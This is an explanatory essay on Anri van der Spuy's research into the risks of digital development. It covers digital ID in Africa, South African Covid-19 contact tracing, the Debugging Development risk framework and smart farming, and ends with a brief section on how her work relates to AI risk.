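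The article does not weigh the money saved against the people harmed. In Uganda's case it may not need to, because the saving comes from checking the government's own payroll, while the harm comes from demanding an ID at clinics and other services. A government could do the first without the second. Compulsory checks on benefits do not always save money. J-PAL's *Digital IDs*, a summary by a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, reports that compulsory biometrics in India's public food distribution excluded people and raised their costs without reducing corruption.

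The three also warned of "technology theatre", in which officials and companies "brandish flashy technology to divert attention from serious policy problems". A government might, for example, launch an ID app while people without birth certificates still cannot register. They thought South Africa's constitution, administrative law and Information Regulator could provide adequate safeguards if the country first decided what data to collect, from whom, and how the state and its suppliers would use it.

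On 1 October 2026 the home affairs minister, Leon Schreiber, demonstrated the first working version of South Africa's digital ID on his own phone. The ID will be voluntary and has no launch date, according to *South Africa's digital ID is here* (van Rooyen, 2026). Schreiber's party, the Democratic Alliance, noted that the venue, Constitution Hill, had once held people jailed under the pass laws, which made identity documents "instruments of control" (*DA backs Min. Schreiber’s digital transformation of Home Affairs*, Polity, 2026). The 2025 article had used the same history as a warning.

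A phone ID could spare people a long trip to one of the department's 329 offices, a complaint Schreiber (2026) acknowledged in *Address by Minister of Home Affairs, at the Home Affairs Quantum Leap*. It does less for people who have no documents or no smartphone. The joint report found that voluntary digital ID had become compulsory in practice in Ghana, Lesotho, Rwanda and Tanzania because so many services required it. Banks are also becoming more involved. Schutters (2026) reported in *Smart thinking* that Schreiber launched a new Home Affairs service at a branch of the bank FNB in August. Executives from Absa and Capitec attended his November speech on the next phase of the partnership. The article's question about what outside companies may do with the data therefore applies to the banks too.

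### Ten more countries

The African Digital Rights Network, a group of researchers from more than 30 countries, has since applied the same fifteen tests to ten other African countries. *Biometric Digital-ID in Africa* (Sesan and Roberts, 2025) covers Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia, Malawi, Namibia, Senegal and Tunisia. Sesan and Roberts credit the earlier study and chose new countries mainly to include more of French- and Arabic-speaking Africa.

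They agree with it on most points. Colonial powers had introduced the first ID systems in seven of the ten countries, foreign funders had often pressed countries to adopt biometrics, and regulators were usually weak. No country fully passed the test on exclusion, and only Ethiopia passed it in part. The 2025 article cites Malawi's savings, but people there without the compulsory ID had lost access to mobile services and public programmes. Roberts is also more suspicious of motives than van der Spuy. In Stuff's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa* (2026), he suggests that some promoters of digital ID may want profit, control of data or surveillance.

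The main difference is that Sesan and Roberts found stronger laws. Ethiopia passed a data protection law in 2024 and a digital ID law in 2025, and Senegal has an active data protection authority that handles complaints and issues sanctions. Botswana fully passed ten of the 15 tests and partly passed four. It failed only the exclusion test, which supports the lesson from the South African case that good data law does not by itself bring people into the system.

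The scores in the table do not always match the report's text. Botswana passes the test on mission creep, but the text describes how its ID became necessary for registering SIM cards and verifying voters without adequate oversight. Senegal fails on redress, although the text describes its redress as relatively strong.

Some of the improvement is real, since several of these laws did not exist in 2021. But the two studies covered different countries, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference comes from progress and how much from the choice of countries. Finding out would require repeating the tests in the first ten countries.

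## The risks of digital development, including AI

A digital ID system that shuts people out usually involves several organisations, including a ministry, its suppliers and often a foreign donor. In her doctoral thesis at LSE, van der Spuy developed a theory of who carries the risk when such projects go wrong. In *Unveiling digital development risks* (2023), she asked how and why risks matter in shaping digital development projects in general, which use digital technologies to pursue goals such as better health, welfare or access to banking.

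### The argument of the thesis

According to an early outline of the project in LSE's older profile, she chose the subject because most research looked for the benefits of getting people online without asking who received them. The outline adds that going online also exposes people to new dangers for which they may be ill-prepared. In the finished thesis, she argues that governments and donors use digital technology as a cure-all, even though its results remain largely speculative and they have not properly defined the risks or the benefits.

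Her central concept is digital development risk, which she defines as the risk that a digital development process will contribute to, or worsen, "uncertain outcome(s) with respect to responsible well-being". Robert Chambers, a British scholar of development, used "responsible well-being" in the 1990s to mean a good life that respects obligations to other people and to later generations. By that standard, a payment app that raised average incomes could still do badly if it exposed its poorest users to fraud.

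She studied two cases, digital ID in Africa and contact-tracing apps in South Africa during the Covid-19 pandemic. She gathered evidence from documents and in-depth interviews with experts, and sorted it by recurring theme. In both cases, she found that the organisations involved tended to avoid defining or managing the risks.

This avoidance leads to what the German sociologist Ulrich Beck called organised irresponsibility, in which many actors help to create a risk but none is accountable for it. Suppose a ministry launches an app for welfare claims without deciding what happens to people who cannot log in. No official is assigned to help them, and no budget covers that help. If a claim fails, the ministry can blame the software, the supplier can say it built what the ministry ordered, and the donor can say it only paid for a pilot.

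Van der Spuy argues that the same avoidance makes "risk arbitrage" possible. She describes powerful actors who ignore risks, play them down or "redesignate" them. In finance, arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between two markets. A comparable move in digital development would be to test a product in a country where, because regulation is weak, a company faces few consequences if the product fails, or to relabel a flaw in the system as the user's lack of digital skills.

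The risk then passes to the people the project was supposed to help, whom Van der Spuy calls "risk beneficiaries". The claimant who cannot log in has to find a way around the problem herself, perhaps by paying a neighbour with a smartphone. Someone with money and a good connection can do this more easily, so the project can widen socio-digital inequality even if it works for most users.

This last step has less direct support than the others. Experts are better placed to describe how ministries and companies behave than how a rejected claim affects a pensioner. However, the digital ID studies in ten countries documented many people whom such systems had excluded.

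It is also hard to tell whether officials are avoiding knowledge of a risk or simply lack it. An official who never asked about exclusion may have preferred not to know, or may have had no staff to find out. The thesis allows for both powerful actors who play down risks and states that lack the capacity to reduce harm. Guidance would help an official who lacks knowledge, but one who gains from leaving a risk undefined will probably change only if someone can hold them liable.

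### Contact tracing in South Africa

The pandemic is a hard test of this argument because governments had to act before anyone knew what would work. South Africa tried using phone location records, a messaging service and a Bluetooth app.

In April 2020, emergency regulations let South Africa's health department demand location records from mobile operators for a national Tracing Database, without telling the people concerned. *South Africa's COVID-19 Tracing Database* (2020), an article in the South African Medical Journal, found compelling public health reasons for the database but warned that it immediately infringed on privacy.

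That month, Van der Spuy wrote "Mobile phone data is useful in coronavirus battle. But are people protected enough?" for The Conversation with Alison Gillwald, Andrew Rens and Gabriella Razzano. The four also wrote the South African chapter, on protecting mobile users' data, for the collection *Data Justice and Covid-19* (2020).

The regulations did make a designated judge, Kate O'Regan, formerly of the Constitutional Court, responsible for privacy. The department had to report to her every week. After the emergency, it had to notify the people whose records it had obtained, and destroy or anonymise the data.

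The messaging service, COVIDConnect, launched more than four months after South Africa's first cases. It ran on WhatsApp and SMS, and people who tested positive supplied the names and contact details of those they had met, according to Daily Maverick's *The trial and error of Covid-19 digital contact tracing in South Africa*. SMS works on a basic phone, so this method reached more people than an app could, but patients could not name strangers who had sat next to them in a minibus taxi.

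COVID Alert SA, the Bluetooth app, could detect contact between strangers. It used a standard designed by Google and Apple, in which phones near each other exchange codes. Users who tested positive could choose to alert the phones that had been close to theirs. The Conversation's *Unpacking the legal and ethical aspects of South Africa's COVID-19 track and trace app* argued that the app did not threaten privacy rights because it stored no personal information. The article also cited a UK study in which people worried more about who ran the tracing than about data theft. Most preferred a health organisation to the government for this role. The South African government owned and managed COVID Alert SA.

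The app's main weakness was that both people in an encounter needed a smartphone. Research ICT Africa's *Contact tracing in South Africa* (2020) reported that about 65% of the urban population and half of the rural population owned one. It also said tracing could curb the virus only if the authorities found half of all positive cases and traced 60% of their contacts within 48 hours.

By a rough calculation, an app alone would have fallen far short. If every urban smartphone owner had installed it and people mixed at random, both people would have had it in about 42% of encounters (0.65 × 0.65). In rural areas the figure would have been 25%. Daily Maverick put actual downloads at just over one million in a country of about 60 million. At that level, random mixing would have put the app on both people's phones in about one encounter in 3,600. Smartphone owners probably meet one another more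 often than random mixing implies, so the true figures were higher, but they would have had to be far higher for the app to matter.

In *Contact tracing survey report*, Johnson (2020) nevertheless recommended expanding the app quickly among people who had smartphones, especially in the big city centres, where exposure and smartphone ownership were highest. That makes sense because the chance of a match rises with the square of the share of people using the app. Johnson also wanted the app in all the official languages and checks that the networks carried its data free of charge, as promised. He recommended regular outside security audits of the central database.

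The case supports van der Spuy's argument in part. A judge, a law and a careful technical design helped protect privacy, but there were no comparable safeguards against exclusion, and people without a suitable phone received no warning. Individuals also had to do much of the work by installing the app, keeping Bluetooth on and reporting their own infection. "We need everybody to play their part," said Tanna, one of the people promoting it. However, public health campaigns always ask for cooperation, and missing out on an app that so few people used probably did little harm, whereas exclusion from a compulsory ID is much more serious.

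In *Control, Extract, Legitimate*, Platzky Miller, Sander and Srinivasan (2022) looked at tracing apps and vaccine passports across Africa. They concluded that these tools largely failed in their public health aims but led to new ways of governing. African states, they point out, have grown partly through their responses to health emergencies since colonial times. They concentrate on what those in power can gain, whereas Van der Spuy looks at who is left with the risk. A government that gains new powers from a tool that doesn't work has less reason to find out why the tool failed, which may help explain the avoidance she describes.

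### *Debugging Development*

While working on her thesis, van der Spuy noticed that people talked about data very differently across the world. In June 2021 she spoke at a roundtable of the Africa Data Leadership Initiative, a network for African policymakers, consumer advocates and companies. Research ICT Africa's *Anri van der Spuy on technologies of risk and more* (2021) reports that she contrasted "data-cynicism" in the Global North with greater optimism in the South, where people talked about using data for development. The cynicism had produced terms such as "surveillance capitalism" and "data colonialism", the idea that companies extract profit from every part of human life much as colonial powers extracted resources. She knew this literature well and had interviewed one of its main authors, Nick Couldry, for an LSE blog the year before.

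In her closing essay on the digital ID study, van der Spuy called arguments that set risk against reward "unhelpfully polarising". She wrote that an ID system need not be harmful, because people choose how to design it.

In 2024 she made this part of a formal framework, *Debugging development*, with Jamie Fuller, Gillwald and Araba Sey. Research ICT Africa produced it with two other African research organisations, CIPIT and the Local Development Research Institute, and first applied it to digital ID. The framework uses Beck's view of risks as the uncertain outcomes, good and bad, of pursuing something people value. Managing risk therefore means both preventing threats and looking for further benefits.

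One objection is that using "risk" for benefits as well as harms blurs warnings. Most people who read that a welfare app carries "risks" expect to hear about harm. If the word also covers faster payments, an official can report a "balanced risk profile" while thousands of claimants lose their grants.

Research ICT Africa's summary of *Debugging development* gives several reasons for considering benefits as well as harms when discussing risk. People speak hopefully of "taking a risk", and one proposed root of the word is an Arabic term for wealth or good fortune. Good and bad effects also often come from the same system. India's Aadhaar cut some of the poorest people off from food rations, but it also helped officials to give Covid-19 vaccinations. Someone who looks only for harm may miss ways to improve a project and may also understand the threats less well. The summary adds that benefits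 and harms need not have equal weight, and that it is probably wiser to spend more on preventing threats than on producing extra benefits.

The point about Aadhaar is much stronger than the one about word origins. It shows that an assessment should cover benefits, but an assessor could do that and still keep the word "risk" for harm. A later article from Research ICT Africa replies that using one tool for harms and another for opportunities might be clumsy. That is a reasonable practical argument, but a single tool will work only if its users keep harms and opportunities separate. Van der Spuy's own phrase "risk beneficiaries" is ironic because it relies on the ordinary meaning of risk as something nobody wants to receive.

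Defining risk by uncertainty can also leave out harm that officials have planned. When a government decides to give refugees no ID, their exclusion is certain, so an assessor who looked only for uncertain outcomes could miss it.

The framework counts an outcome as harmful to the extent that it sets back a human right, and as beneficial to the extent that it protects or advances one. The authors chose rights because people with very different moral and political views accept them, and because they cover social and environmental concerns as well as economic gain. Rights also give assessors a more definite standard than the thesis's "responsible well-being", since treaties and courts have spelled out what many of them require. Using rights also reduces the problems caused by counting benefits as risks. Many rights belong to individuals, so one person's vaccination does not make up for another's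 loss of food. However, African human rights instruments also emphasise collective rights, and under these a gain for a whole community could hide losses to some of its members.

Rights are less useful for deciding who must act, because human rights treaties mainly bind states, while many digital systems depend on foreign companies and donors. To use the framework on a project, an assessor identifies the specific threats and opportunities, maps the organisations and groups involved, and assigns each risk to someone who must manage it. The last step addresses organised irresponsibility. But the framework is voluntary, and the thesis found that the organisations with the most power over these projects tend to avoid this exercise. The framework is probably most useful to an outsider, such as a regulator or campaign group, who can publish a list of the risks that no one is managing.

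### Smart farming and the green transition

Van der Spuy and a colleague extended the framework to climate projects in a paper for the June 2025 Data for Policy conference in The Hague. The book of abstracts, *Data for Policy 2025 (DfP'25)* (eds. Giest and Klievink, 2025), lists a contribution on this subject as "Risk and inequality in Africa's data-driven green transitions". The colleague described the work in *Reinterpreting risk at the Data for Policy conference* (Research ICT Africa, 2025). One example is the smart electricity grid, which uses data to save energy but needs data centres that consume a lot of power and water.

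The other main example is a platform that uses satellites and sensors to advise farmers. A government promotes it as a way to cope with climate change and relies on a foreign company to run the infrastructure and handle the data. The advice may be poor because the data are biased, or smallholders may be unable to use the service. Responsibility is then spread so widely that nobody is held accountable.

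Suppose most of the data come from large irrigated farms, and the platform sends all its users in a district advice to plant early. Farmers with irrigation do well, but a smallholder who depends on rain loses her seedlings in a dry spell. The ministry says it only recommended the service, the company points out that she was free to ignore the advice, and she pays for new seed. Her neighbour has no smartphone, so he never received the advice and keeps his crop, but in a good year he would miss the gains from such advice.

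Before the launch, an assessor using the framework would list the threat to the smallholder's livelihood alongside the chance of better harvests. The company might then have to test its advice on rain-fed plots, and the ministry might have to offer advice by radio and set up a fund for losses. These duties cost money, which is one reason a ministry or company might prefer to leave the risk undefined.

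The farming example illustrates the theory but does not test it, since it names no country, platform or actual crop failure. The researchers planned to add evidence from African case studies and Research ICT Africa's After Access surveys, which are nationally representative and record how different groups use digital services. With such data they could estimate how many farmers a phone-based service would miss. They hoped to publish a full paper in the journal Data & Policy in December 2025, but it does not appear to have come out.

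### What she has said about AI

LSE says van der Spuy's research covers the risks of AI for underserved people in low- and middle-income countries, and lists "AI risk in development" among her areas of expertise. However, she appears to have published no separate paper on AI, and nothing on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI.

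Research ICT Africa's submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, has a chapter on AI that covers data governance, biometric identification and labour. The submission argues that adding AI to societies with unequal internet access makes inequality worse. People who are seldom online leave little data, so automated decisions tend to discriminate against them, and better design can correct only some of this. Gillwald and Sey helped to prepare the submission. Van der Spuy is not a named contributor, so its positions are not necessarily hers. In her 2021 talk, however, she had presented the same "digital inequality paradox", that inequality can grow as more people and services go online.

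Her published work suggests that if a social security agency bought a model from a foreign company to screen grant applications, she would probably ask who had defined the possible errors, whose rights they affected, and who had to correct them. A rejected applicant would face much the same difficulty as the smallholder who received bad planting advice. "AI risk" in this sense is mainly about how institutions use AI and who is harmed by its mistakes, and even quite simple software can create it.

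Researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned with what very capable AI systems might do even when institutions try to manage them. Beck wrote about organised irresponsibility with nuclear and chemical disasters in mind, so his idea could also be applied to catastrophic AI risks, but none of van der Spuy's listed publications makes that connection.
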